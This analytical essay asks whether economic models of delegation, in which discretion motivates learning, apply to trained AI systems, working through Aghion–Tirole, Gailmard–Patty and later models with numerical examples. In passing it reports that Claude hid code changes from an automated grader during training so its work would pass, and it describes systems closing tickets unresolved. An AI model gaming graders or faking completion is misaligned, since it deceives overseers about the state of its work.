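# Do delegation models in which discretion motivates learning apply to trained AI systems?

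## Delegation, expertise and how an AI system acquires its competence

Delegation means giving someone else a decision that one has the authority to make. Economists and political scientists have studied it mostly in governments and firms, and some of their models rely on the idea that people learn more about a matter when they expect to decide it. If they do, a superior may benefit from giving up some control or from choosing a subordinate who disagrees with her somewhat. Companies that build or use AI systems now also decide what to delegate to them, for example, whether a system may change a customer's software without asking first. Whether the reasoning about learning applies to AI systems is an open question.

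An official knows that she will make a permit decision. She cares about the outcome, so she reads the four-hundred-page file even though nobody pays her extra to do it. If her superior had kept the decision, she might have skimmed the file.

A coding system is in a different position. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. If a firm installed the model in November and then debated whether to let it merge its own changes unreviewed, neither decision would make it a better programmer, because Anthropic had settled its programming skill months before. The decision might still affect how much of the firm's code the model reads before changing anything.

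### Principals, agents and the ally principle

The principal is the party that holds authority and may delegate some of it. The agent is the person, office or machine that receives the decision or task. The AI industry also uses "agent" for an AI that uses tools to act over many steps and can gather information along the way, but "agentic system" is a less confusing name for that. Discretion is the range of decisions the agent may make without anyone overruling it.

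*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007), a formal model of the American civil service, represents discretion as a number, D. The legislature sets D, and the official may choose any policy x between −D and D. The outcome is y = x + ω, where ω stands for circumstances that the legislature cannot see. The legislature wants y to be 0, while the official prefers some other outcome, p. Bias is the distance between p and 0 and does not imply prejudice or bad faith. Expertise is knowledge that improves the decision, which in this model means knowing ω.

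Suppose, for illustration, that ω is equally likely to be −4 or +4, and the legislature loses one point for every unit by which the outcome misses 0. If it decides by itself, its average loss is at least 4. An official who knows ω and can act freely will offset it and bring about her own preferred outcome, p. The legislature then loses 1 if p = 1 and 3 if p = 3. It does better with either official than by deciding itself, and better still with the one who disagrees less, because both know ω and differ only in the outcome they choose. This is why the ally principle says that a principal should delegate to the available agent whose preferences are closest to hers.

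How much discretion to give is a separate question. If the legislature sets D at 4, the official with p = 1 would prefer x = 5 when ω is −4 but can go no higher than 4, which produces the legislature's ideal outcome. The average loss falls from 1 to 0.5. At D = 1 she can hardly respond to circumstances, and the loss rises to 3. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms: delegation uses the agent's information but also lets the agent steer the decision, while a tight limit reduces that steering but makes the decision less responsive.

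Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, notes that the ally principle holds when the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their preferences. Even then, it can fail. In Jo's model, an agency consists of a boss and a subordinate, and the subordinate's actions are hard for the boss to reverse. The legislature can then do better with non-allies, because the policy it gets depends on both of them. The evidence from American legislatures is mixed. By Jo's account, Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government, while Volden found no such link in state welfare policy between 1935 and 1996.

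The condition that matters most for learning is the one about information. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly many results in the field depend on treating uncertainty as fixed. But officials have to learn about the cases they handle. When expertise is endogenous, meaning that the agent chooses how much of it to acquire, she must put in learning effort, the work of finding out what she needs to know before deciding. She has little reason to make that effort unless she can use what she finds. Discretion therefore gives her a reason to acquire knowledge as well as letting her use it. Endogenous expertise also changes the choice of agent. In the example, an official who never learns ω leaves the legislature with an average loss of 4, however close her views are to its own. With D at 4, the legislature would rather have the official with p =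 3 who has studied (a loss of 1.5) than the ally who has not. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, identify conditions under which a principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one for this sort of reason.

Gailmard and Patty divide officials into "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about pay. Discretion motivates zealots to learn, but not slackers. Zealots would learn even if they agreed with the legislature on everything, so disagreement does not drive their effort. The mechanism therefore requires an agent who decides how much to learn, bears the burden of learning, and has a stake in the decision that follows.

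It seems doubtful that a machine has a stake in the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the vocabulary of delegation directly to AI systems, treating a system's access to data, tools and actions as the scope of the delegation, but holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. It attributes divergence from the principal's aims to gaps in specification, as when a system is told to resolve tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. On this view, an AI system can be biased, in that it pursues a different objective from the one the principal wanted, yet lack whatever made the official read her file. Perhaps a trained objective can have the same effect as caring about the outcome. Judging that requires knowing where such objectives and skills come from.

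### How a language model acquires its competence

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The developer sets these numbers in a process called training, before anyone uses the model.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction for the next token (a word or part of one) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. The developer chooses the text and how much of it to use. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 10 trillion tokens of broad material, then another trillion from the same collection after stricter quality filtering, then 0.9 trillion that increased the length of documents the model could handle and introduced examples of reasoning and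 tool use. Many developers add a stage of mid-training, which *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, defines as continued pretraining aimed at particular capabilities. Mid-training can use far less text than pretraining. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists 7.1 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 100 billion for mid-training.

Post-training follows pretraining, and its largest part is now reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs software tests, or a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. The developer picks the tasks, designs the grader and pays for the computing. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*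 that this is the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful.

Much of a model's competence comes from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news page oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) includes a table of figures from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. Better text prediction explains almost none of each gap, though reinforcement learning may not explain all of it.

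Reinforcement learning looks more like an official's learning than pretraining does, since the model acts and its later behaviour depends on the results. But the resemblance is weak in the respects that matter here. The model does not decide how many practice tasks to do or supply the resources for them, and it gets no less practice if its eventual users plan to give it little discretion. The reward is also only as reliable as the grader. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that during some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated system grading its work, so that the work would pass. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to investigate before acting, if the grader's scores favour that, or merely to make its work look finished.

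Two recent developments complicate the picture of a developer who chooses everything, stage by stage. First, researchers can merge the stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes batches that mix pretraining text, mid-training text and reinforcement learning in one run, though the researchers still set the proportions as a target fraction of tokens. Second, AI systems do more and more of the development work, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), and models already generate some of the text on which later models train. A system that designs exercises for its successor makes choices about that model's learning rather than its own, and the developer can override them.

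If expected discretion affects learning at this stage, it does so through the developer, who may spend more on training a system that customers intend to leave unsupervised. Permissions set after training cannot affect what the system learned during it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and the same training, but Mythos has wider discretion. Fable blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same arrangement for the next version in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the company's account of how it trains the models.

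### What a trained system can still find out

Run time is the period in which a trained model works on a task. Its weights normally stay fixed, but it can still take in new information. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) describes systems that search for information, write and run code, and call outside tools, and whose later decisions depend on what they observed earlier.

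Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on some dates. The model may first write out intermediate steps, which developers call reasoning tokens. It may then produce a command to search the code for date handling. Software around the model runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the next output depends on that longer input. The model may run a test that reproduces the crash, or send the user a question about the server's time zone. Or it may propose a repair without taking any of these steps. At each step the model produces either another inquiry or an answer, and in that limited sense the system chooses how much to learn before it acts.

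An agentic system can work on a task for a long time. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. At Anthropic's rate for these models, $40 per million output tokens, an extra 50,000 tokens cost the customer $2. An official who stays late over a file gives up her own evening, but an agentic system makes no obvious equivalent sacrifice, unless its training or instructions have made it economical with tokens. Developers and users can also use effort settings to change how much the system reasons and searches, so a longer investigation is not by itself evidence of motive.

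Learning during training changes the model's weights, and the developer controls and pays for it. Learning within a task changes only the text the model is working from. This learning depends partly on the system's own outputs and is lost when the task ends unless something stores it.

The remaining case is learning kept between tasks. A system may save notes on a firm's code and read them again the following week, or a developer may use records of past work to train the next model. Anthropic, for instance, says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include users' bug reports and conversations they have expressly released for training. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says that one difference between artificial and human delegation is that the artificial agent is not fixed when the principal delegates.

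Most of an official's expertise is lasting. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials learn the details of one policy area. This knowledge is worth much less in any other job, and learning it is worth the effort partly because they expect to use it for years. An AI system's saved notes on one firm's code are similarly specific to that firm. But the firm or the developer usually decides whether the system may keep them, and the system has no career in which to benefit from having read a file thoroughly today.

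Formal models are a good starting point because building one requires specifying who bears the burden of learning and who benefits from it. Researchers can use these models to show that wider discretion leads to more learning under given assumptions, and can test which conclusions still hold when the official is replaced by a developer or by a system working on a task. This would not establish that any existing language model weighs burdens and benefits as the assumed agent does.

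In a controlled experiment, a researcher can keep the weights fixed, change the reward, the payer or the decision-maker in the task description, and measure how much a model investigates. Any difference must then come from learning within the task. However, a model trained on human writing may reproduce how people respond to incentives without having anything at stake. Data from deployed products come from real tasks on which users spend real money, and they can show how often systems search, test or ask before acting. But users tend to give more freedom to systems they already trust, on tasks they think suitable, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the freedom itself.

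## How discretion motivates learning in the original models

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an influential model in which a superior gives up authority so that a subordinate will learn more. A principal and an agent, such as a chief executive and a division manager choosing a site for a warehouse, can carry out one project or none. They start with at least three candidate sites that they cannot tell apart. At least one site would be very bad for each of them, so a person who has learned nothing would rather build nothing than pick one at random.

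The executive's favourite site would bring her a profit of B. The manager's favourite would bring him a private benefit of b, which might consist of perks, useful experience or an easier job during building. The two may favour the same site. Two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, measure congruence, which is how much each party gains when the other gets its way. The executive expects a profit of αB if the manager's favourite goes ahead, and he expects a benefit of βb if hers does. If α is 0.9, she loses a tenth of her profit on average when he gets his way.

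The principal first decides who will have formal authority, meaning the right to choose. She and the agent then investigate separately and in private. The agent picks an effort e, which is also his chance of learning what every site would be worth. Otherwise he learns nothing. The principal's effort E works the same way. Effort is a burden, and each further step towards certainty adds more to it than the last. Afterwards the person without formal authority shares as much information as he or she likes, and the other chooses.

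Four situations can arise at that point:

| Who knows the payoffs | Principal kept authority | Principal delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Her favourite: she gets B, he gets βb | His favourite: she gets αB, he gets b |
| Only the principal | Her favourite: B and βb | Her favourite: B and βb |
| Only the agent | His favourite: αB and b | His favourite: αB and b |
| Neither | No project: 0 and 0 | No project: 0 and 0 |

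A party who doesn't know the payoffs accepts the other's suggestion because it is worth something on average and the alternative is worth nothing. So an uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal even when she has kept the right to refuse it. Aghion and Tirole say the agent then has real authority, while the principal has only formal authority. Transferring formal authority changes the choice only when both parties know the payoffs.

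That one case is enough to change how hard the agent works. Suppose the principal has kept authority. If she learns the payoffs, which happens with probability E, he gets βb whether he has studied or not, so his work was wasted. If she does not, his knowledge is the difference between b and nothing. Learning is therefore worth (1 − E)b to him. He raises his effort until the cost of a little more, g′(e), equals that gain:

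g′(e) = (1 − E)b.

Now suppose she has delegated. If she stays ignorant, his knowledge is still worth b. If she learns the payoffs, his knowledge is no longer useless, because he can choose his own favourite and get b, where in ignorance he would have followed her suggestion and got βb. Adding the two cases gives (1 − E)b + E(1 − β)b, and his effort satisfies

g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b.

The right-hand side has grown by E(1 − β)b, and since extra effort gets steadily more burdensome, he chooses a higher level of effort. The increase depends on how likely she was to overrule him and how much he would have lost if she had. If she never learns anything, or if he likes her favourite as much as his own (β = 1), formal authority doesn't increase his effort.

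### What the principal gains

The principal's payoff, before the cost of her own investigation, is EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps authority and eαB + (1 − e)EB if she delegates. Take B = 1, b = 0.8, α = 0.9 and β = 0.6, hold E at 0.5, and let the agent's effort cost him e²/2, so that g′(e) = e. If she keeps authority, he chooses e = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and she gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.68. If she delegates, he chooses e = (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.56, and her payoff rises to 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.724. The agent also gains from delegation, as his payoff after the cost of his effort rises from 0.32 to about 0.40.

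Holding E fixed understates the change, because the principal also has less reason to investigate once the agent can ignore what she finds. If investigating reduces her payoff by 0.64E², she picks E = 0.5 under retained authority, as before, but only 0.25 under delegation. The agent can then rely less on her suggestions, so he raises his effort to 0.68. After that reduction, her payoff is 0.52 if she keeps authority and 0.652 if she delegates. Much of the gain comes from the time she saves by investigating less.

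Delegation doesn't always benefit the principal, even when it makes the agent work harder. If E rises to 0.9, perhaps because the principal already knows the business well, the agent's effort is 0.08 when she keeps authority and 0.368 when she delegates. But her payoff from delegating is 0.9 however hard he works, because his choice is worth only as much to her as her own 90% chance of knowing. Keeping authority gives her slightly more, 0.907. Aghion and Tirole show that, in general, a principal whose chance of knowing is at least α should keep the decision.

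A principal who keeps her authority cannot get the extra effort just by promising to leave the agent alone, because he can foresee that she will gain by overruling him once she knows the payoffs. Aghion and Tirole describe ways to make such a promise believable. One way is for the principal to be too busy to interfere often. An executive with many subordinates cannot investigate everything, so each of them expects to get his proposals through. In their model, the best size of firm always leaves the superior somewhat overloaded. Another way is for the principal to have a reputation for stepping in only on important matters.

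In the laboratory, people respond to authority more strongly than their material interests require. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had people play a game based on this model. Players often kept authority when they would have earned more by delegating. Those in control put in too much effort, and many subordinates put in too little. People therefore seem to value being in charge for its own sake, in addition to b. This gives an agent with authority more reason to learn, but it also makes the principal reluctant to delegate.

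### When authority does not raise effort

The result depends on closer supervision discouraging the agent, and often supervision does the opposite. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which everybody knows beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as tax evasion or embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. In their own model, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, and a principal who investigates more makes the agent's contribution matter less. Supervision of a coding system could be of either kind. A reviewer who checks whether the system has deleted a test is monitoring it, while one who works out the repair herself makes the system's contribution matter less, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

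Delegation can also reduce effort if the agent can benefit from a project without learning anything more. A referee suggested this case to Aghion and Tirole. The agent knows, without any study, that one project would harm the principal but give the agent b_A, more than the βb he would get from the principal's preferred project. With authority, he can always fall back on that project, so learning is worth only b − b_A to him. With b = 0.8 and b_A = 0.6, his effort under delegation is 0.2, half his effort when the principal keeps control. The remedy is to forbid that project, or keep a veto over it, while delegating the rest. An agentic system that can close tickets without resolving them has a similar fallback if training has made closed tickets rewarding to it.

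Finally, Aghion and Tirole assume in their basic model that pay cannot motivate the agent. When they later relax this assumption, a bonus for profitable projects raises effort, as discretion does, and gives the principal less reason to check up on the agent. Discretion is one way to motivate learning, and it matters most where the principal cannot pay directly for learning or results.

### Officials who care and officials who do not

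Such payments are hard to arrange in government. In Gailmard and Patty's model of the civil service, the official decides whether to make the effort to gain expertise after the legislature has set her discretion, D. The legislature never sees the circumstances, ω, so it never has better information with which to overrule her. A narrow D still discourages learning, because she cannot act on what she finds.

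In the earlier example, ω is −4 or +4 with equal chances. If the official whose preferred outcome is 1 loses a point for every unit by which the outcome misses it, her average loss without knowledge of ω is 4, whatever the limit. With no discretion, knowing ω is worth nothing to her because her average loss is still 4. The knowledge is worth 1 point at D = 1, 3.5 at D = 4, and the full 4 once D reaches 5. If becoming an expert lost her 3 points, she would do it at D = 4 but not at D = 1.

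In the model, a zealot is an official who cares about policy, and a slacker is one who does not. A slacker gains nothing from expertise, so he never acquires it. The legislature would benefit if he did, because an expert with no agenda of his own would carry out its wishes exactly. If the legislature and its officials disagree at all, the only experts it can have are zealots who bend policy towards their own views.

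The legislature also can't always have the first of these. Suppose an official's preferred outcome is 8. Even if she knew ω and had the D that suited the legislature best, the legislature's average loss would be 4. It can do just as well by giving her no discretion, and then she has no reason to learn. Gailmard and Patty prove more generally that if the two sides' preferences are far enough apart, the legislature stops delegating and the official doesn't acquire expertise.

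Gailmard and Patty also assume that expertise costs more than an official can recover in one period, but less than she can recover in two. In the example, an official whose cost of learning is 6 points cannot recover it in one period at D = 4, though two such periods would give her 7. She therefore has to expect both to keep her job and to have discretion later. The legislature cannot commit to granting that discretion, because it sets D again in the second period in its own interest. But by then an expert is more useful to it with more discretion, so she can count on getting some. Job security raises the cost that a zealot is willing to bear. Zealots also accept lower pay than they could earn elsewhere, because they work partly for control over policy, while slackers leave after one period.

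An official's incentive to learn also depends on the kind of expertise. Gailmard and Patty distinguish general expertise, which other employers would also pay for, from relationship-specific expertise, such as knowledge of an agency's records system or the fine points of its policies. The labour market rewards general expertise, so people acquire it even if the legislature offers nothing. An official who acquires specific expertise lacks this outside reward and also risks her superiors using it in ways she dislikes, so she may choose not to acquire it. Their argument holds even if only some of the expertise is specific.

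By this division, most of what a language model learns in training is general. A developer that can sell programming skill to thousands of firms has reason to pay for that training, however much discretion any one firm plans to allow. Discretion is more likely to affect how much a system learns about something specific to one firm, such as its billing code.

### Why an ally may not be the best choice

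So far discretion has given the agent a reason to learn, but nothing has shown that the principal should want an agent who disagrees with her. A simple formula shows what that would take. Let d be the distance between the agent's preferences and the principal's, e(d) the effort that an agent at that distance makes, and V(e) the loss she suffers from decisions made in ignorance, which falls as effort rises. Her total loss is

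L(d) = d² + V(e(d)).

If effort does not depend on d, the second term is constant and the best distance is zero, which is the ally principle. If effort does depend on d, the slope of the loss is 2d + V′(e)e′(d), which equals V′(e)e′(0) at d = 0. Since V′ is negative, this slope is negative whenever distance raises learning there, and the principal does better with an agent who disagrees with her slightly. A very small disagreement adds very little to her loss because the distance is squared, while the extra learning grows in proportion to the distance.

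Suppose V(e) = 1 − e and e(d) = 0.4 + 0.2d. The principal's loss is 0.60 with the ally (d = 0) and falls to its minimum of 0.59 with an agent at a distance of d = 0.1. The loss is 0.60 again at d = 0.2, and beyond that she is worse off than with the ally. In this example, the best amount of disagreement is small and reduces her loss by only 0.01.

Both halves of the argument can fail. In the civil-service example, an official's distance from the legislature lowers the value of learning. With D at 4, knowing ω is worth 4 points to an official who agrees with the legislature, 3.5 to the one who wants an outcome of 1, and 2.5 to the one who wants 3, because the limit keeps more distant officials from fully using what they know. In this example, the ally is the better choice on both counts.

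In Aghion and Tirole's model, distance raises learning under delegation because a lower β makes the principal's choice worse for the agent. But the principal's loss from disagreement need not be flat near zero. In one special case they describe, only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the chance that the parties prefer the same one. With the numbers used above and E held at 0.5, an agent in full agreement gives the principal a payoff of 0.70. If agreement drops to 0.9, his effort rises from 0.40 to 0.44, but her payoff falls to 0.676. With that cost of effort, the principal does better with a closer agent for any fixed E below 1, even though disagreement makes the agent work harder and she can have good reason to delegate.

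Ball and Gao find that a little bias can help, though not because biased people are more diligent. Their principal chooses which decisions the agent may take, and she may exclude some in the middle of the range. The agent then chooses an effort, which is his chance of learning the true state. If he fails to learn it, he would like to take the decision that is best on average. Ruling out that decision makes failing to learn worse for him, so he works harder. Removing some discretion therefore encourages learning here, just as forbidding the easy project did.

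The hole also adds to the principal's loss, and bias can reduce the added loss. Suppose the right decision is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and losses are squared distances from the preferred decision. For a principal who knows nothing more, 0.5 is best. If the agent is unbiased and she forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6, an ignorant agent chooses 0.4, say, which adds 0.1 squared, or 0.01, to her loss. Now suppose the agent always prefers a decision 0.02 higher than she does, and she moves the whole permitted set up by 0.02. His options are the same relative to his preferences, so he makes the same effort to learn. When he is ignorant he chooses 0.42, which adds only 0.0064 to her loss. When he is informed, his decisions are 0.02 too high for her, which adds 0.0004 on average. She does better with the biased agent than with the unbiased one unless he succeeds in learning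 more than nine times in ten.

Ball and Gao's proof works in this way, by shifting the set and holding effort constant, so e(d) does not need to rise. The proof does require effort to respond strongly enough to incentives that the principal would want a hole in the set even for an unbiased agent. In their main numerical example, the best bias is never more than about 0.045, whereas a principal facing an agent who already knows everything would find delegation worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5. A principal who took this result as advice to hire people she disagrees with would usually choose someone too biased.

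Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, get a similar result from differences in belief. Their principal and agent both want to match the action to the true state, but they disagree about how likely each state is. The agent bears the whole cost of learning, so he learns less than the principal would like.

They begin with a case in which the agent either learns which of two actions is right or learns nothing. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An agent who thinks action R is right with probability 0.7 can expect 0.7 without learning. If finding out would reduce his payoff by 0.4, he would end up with 0.6, so he doesn't. A less certain agent, who thinks the two actions are equally likely to be right, expects only 0.5 without learning, so he finds out. The principal, who also thinks R is right with probability 0.7, expects a correct decision 70%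 of the time from the first agent and gets one every time from the second.

In the full model the agent also chooses what to look into, which limits how much doubt the principal wants him to have, because an agent whose beliefs differ from hers directs his research differently than she would. Ilinov and colleagues show that if she gives R a probability of μ_p, the best agent for her gives it √μ_p / (√μ_p + √(1 − μ_p)). He leans the same way as she does but less strongly, giving R a probability of about 0.60 when hers is 0.7, and 0.75 when hers is 0.9.

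Their formulas also give a sense of how much a small misalignment can help. Suppose learning is just hard enough that an agent who shares the principal's belief of 0.7 that R is correct would, by her estimate, decide correctly 80% of the time. He would be right about 95% of the time when R is correct and only 44% of the time when it is not, because he concentrates on the case he expects. An agent with a belief of 0.60 would be right about 89% and 66% of the time, for an overall rate of 82%. An agent who leans neither way would be right 80% of the time overall. In another version of their abstract, Ilinov and colleagues say that the benefit of a small misalignment always outweighs its downside. The benefit can be very modest, though, and if learning is hard enough, even the best agent learns nothing.

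In this model, a difference in preferences can produce the same behaviour as a difference in beliefs. An agent who shares the principal's belief but slightly prefers the option she thinks less likely would investigate and decide the same way as the more doubtful agent. This equivalence depends on payoffs that reward only a correct match, and Ilinov and colleagues show that it fails for some other payoffs.

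They also show that the principal's best choice of agent is the same whether the agent makes the decision or only recommends one. He investigates because he is unsure of the answer and cares about it, and she will follow his advice anyway. So if an AI system searches more when its instructions make the answer seem uncertain, it is behaving like this agent, but that does not show how it would respond to being given the decision.

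### What the mechanism assumes

Aghion and Tirole, and later Gailmard and Patty, argue that discretion motivates learning. Their argument depends on five assumptions about the agent that are easy to accept for an official or a division manager. Each assumption could be false for an AI system, and for different reasons in training and at run time.

1. The agent chooses how much to learn. If someone else fixes e, authority affects only who decides, and in the warehouse example an effort stuck at 0.40 would make delegation a small loss for the principal.

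2. The agent bears the cost of learning. If study cost the manager nothing, he would learn everything he could under either arrangement, since even a small chance of using the knowledge would be worth having. An agent that spends other people's money might investigate a great deal without discretion having anything to do with it.

3. The agent cares about the decision. This is the difference between zealots and slackers. With b at zero, effort is zero whoever has authority.

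4. The agent foresees its discretion. The manager works harder because he knows that the executive cannot overrule him. If she delegated and forgot to tell him, his effort would stay where it was.

5. The agent chooses its effort after the principal has settled its discretion, or at a time when it can credibly expect to have it. The official in the civil service studies on the strength of discretion that she does not have yet, because she can see that the legislature will later want to grant it. An agent that had finished learning before anyone could form such an expectation would have had nothing to respond to.

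## Models in which the developer fixes the AI's competence

Most of these assumptions are false of a language model in training. The developer, rather than the model, decides how much training to do and pays for it. The model also can't foresee how much discretion it will have, because the same weights go to customers who will give it very different permissions, and many of them haven't yet decided to buy it during training. The assumption that the agent cares about the decision is the most debatable, because reinforcement learning might give a model something like a preference between outcomes. But even then, that preference wouldn't change how much training the developer runs.

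A firm can also order extra training on its own records after deciding what to delegate. The learning then follows the delegation decision, as the mechanism requires, but the firm chooses and pays for it. The firm may well spend more on training a system to which it plans to give discretion, but that would be the firm acting on its own plans, without any response from the agent.

### An agent whose effort does not respond

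In the warehouse example, suppose the executive replaces the division manager with an AI system. Training has given it a 0.40 chance of working out what every site is worth, whoever makes the decision, and its favourite is the site that scores best on its trained objective. E stays at 0.5 and α at 0.9. Keeping authority gives her 0.68, as it did with the manager. Delegating to the AI gives her 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.66. Delegating to the manager gave her 0.724, because his effort rose to 0.56.

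Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the general result for any fixed e and E:

[EB + (1 − E)eαB] − [eαB + (1 − e)EB] = E·e·(1 − α)·B.

Both parties know the payoffs with probability E·e, and in that case the executive loses (1 − α)B by letting the system choose. Keeping authority is therefore never worse for her, and it is strictly better unless the system's preferred option is as good for her as her own or one of the two never learns anything.

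This holds even if she can adjust her own investigation. Much of her gain from delegating to the manager came from the time she saved, but with the AI system she can save the same time by investigating less and still keep the right to decide. Better training doesn't reverse the result either. If the system's chance of knowing rises to 0.9 and hers stays at 0.5, she gets 0.905 with authority and 0.86 without it, so the right to overrule is worth more than before.

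Aghion and Tirole also consider fixed efforts in a version of their model with many decisions, and find a different reason to delegate. An agent will work for less if he gets control over matters he cares about, so the principal should delegate the decisions that matter most to him relative to how much they matter to her. This reason doesn't apply to an AI system either, because it draws no wage and can't turn down the job.

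When the developer fixes the AI's competence, the ally principle holds in full again. The second term in the loss formula, L(d) = d² + V(e(d)), is now a constant, so the best distance between principal and agent is zero. With effort fixed at 0.4, the principal's loss is 0.60 with an ally and 0.61 with an agent at a distance of 0.1. When distance raised effort, the same disagreement reduced her loss to 0.59. Ball and Gao's gap in the permitted decisions and Ilinov and colleagues' more doubtful agent also lose their purpose, because each makes decisions slightly worse in order to increase learning, and learning can no longer increase.

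However, systems for sale differ in competence as well as preferences, and the principal's choice between them can depend on how much she delegates. Suppose one system knows the payoffs with probability 0.9, but its favourite is worth only 0.8 to the executive. A second knows them with probability 0.7 and has the same preferences as she does. If she keeps authority, the first system is slightly better for her, at 0.86 against 0.85. If she delegates, the second is much better, at 0.85 against 0.77. The ranking changes because she can use her own knowledge to overrule the first system's choice only if she keeps authority.

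### Reasons to delegate that remain

The formula includes no cost for keeping authority, but in practice someone has to wait for the principal's answer. If the warehouse would bring the executive $1 million at its best site, the 0.02 difference makes her right to overrule worth $20,000. If waiting for her approval would cost more than that, she should let the system go ahead. If she is too busy to study the sites and has only a 5% chance of knowing the answer, the right is worth $2,000, and a fairly short delay would justify delegating.

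In Aghion and Tirole's analysis of urgent decisions, the principal examines a proposal after the agent has made it, and the project earns nothing until she approves. If she ignores interest, she should approve at once unless her initial chance per hour of finding the answer, multiplied by the number of hours the project will be useful, is greater than α/(1 − α). When α is 0.9, that ratio is 9, so a reviewer who starts with a 10% chance per hour should examine a proposed repair only if it will stay useful for more than 90 hours. When α is 0.5, the threshold falls to 10 hours.

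The argument for overloading a manager with subordinates doesn't carry over, because it depends on subordinates working harder when they expect less interference. If effort is fixed, an extra subordinate adds only his own output and takes some of the manager's attention, so she should stop adding subordinates when the next one's output would be worth no more than the attention he takes. Running so many agentic systems that she approves everything unread doesn't improve their training. She may still be right to do it if her time is worth more elsewhere, but she then has a strong reason to pick systems whose goals match hers.

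### An AI that changes how hard people work

Even when the AI's competence is fixed, someone else's learning may depend on who decides. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a principal who has both an AI and a human employee. The employee might be the driver of a lorry that can drive itself, or a hiring manager who uses a program to filter job applicants. Such employees may want to drive too fast or discriminate between applicants, but they may also notice roadworks or applicants' qualities that the AI's data leave out.

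The AI does the investigating that the principal did in the original model. It learns the payoffs with probability E and then picks or recommends the principal's favourite project. Developing the AI may be expensive, but each further decision takes it no effort, so E is a feature of the product that everyone knows in advance. The principal gives final authority to either the AI or the human. The rest follows the original model, except that only the human chooses how much effort to make.

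The same conditions determine the human's effort and the division manager's, so the human works harder when he makes the decision. The better the AI is, the less he works, whoever decides. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". They ask whether a principal might therefore want a less reliable AI than she could have.

In their simplest case, b = 1 and the effort cost is e²/2 (γ = 1 in their notation). If B = 1, α = 0.9 and the AI has authority, the human's effort is 1 − E and the principal gets E + 0.9(1 − E)².

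| AI's reliability (E) | Human's effort | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Without the AI, the human always learns the payoffs, and the principal gets 0.90. An AI that knows the answer 44% of the time reduces this to about 0.72, because in the remaining cases the human now knows the answer only 56% of the time. The principal gains from the AI only if it knows the answer more than about 89% of the time.

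The result depends on the human being very good alone. If his benefit is halved to b = 0.5, he learns the payoffs only half the time without an AI, and the principal gets 0.45. An AI with a reliability of 0.44 now raises her payoff to 0.58, and any improvement in the AI raises it further. With this cost of effort, a weak AI does harm only if bα is above 0.5, so that the human alone was already earning her more than half of her best profit. Athey and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the principal always wants the better AI if the human's preferences are far enough from hers or his effort responds only weakly. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, a 2026 paper with a different model, also finds that lost human effort can outweigh the contribution of an unreliable AI. In one case, effort holds steady as the AI improves and then drops at a threshold.

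Giving the human authority reduces the damage. If β is 0.6, the human's effort with an AI whose reliability is 0.44 is 0.74, and the principal gets 0.78 instead of 0.72. Human authority remains better until E reaches about 0.87. Athey and colleagues also give a simpler condition, αβ ≤ 1, that would always favour AI authority at this cost of effort, but it doesn't follow from their payoff formulas.

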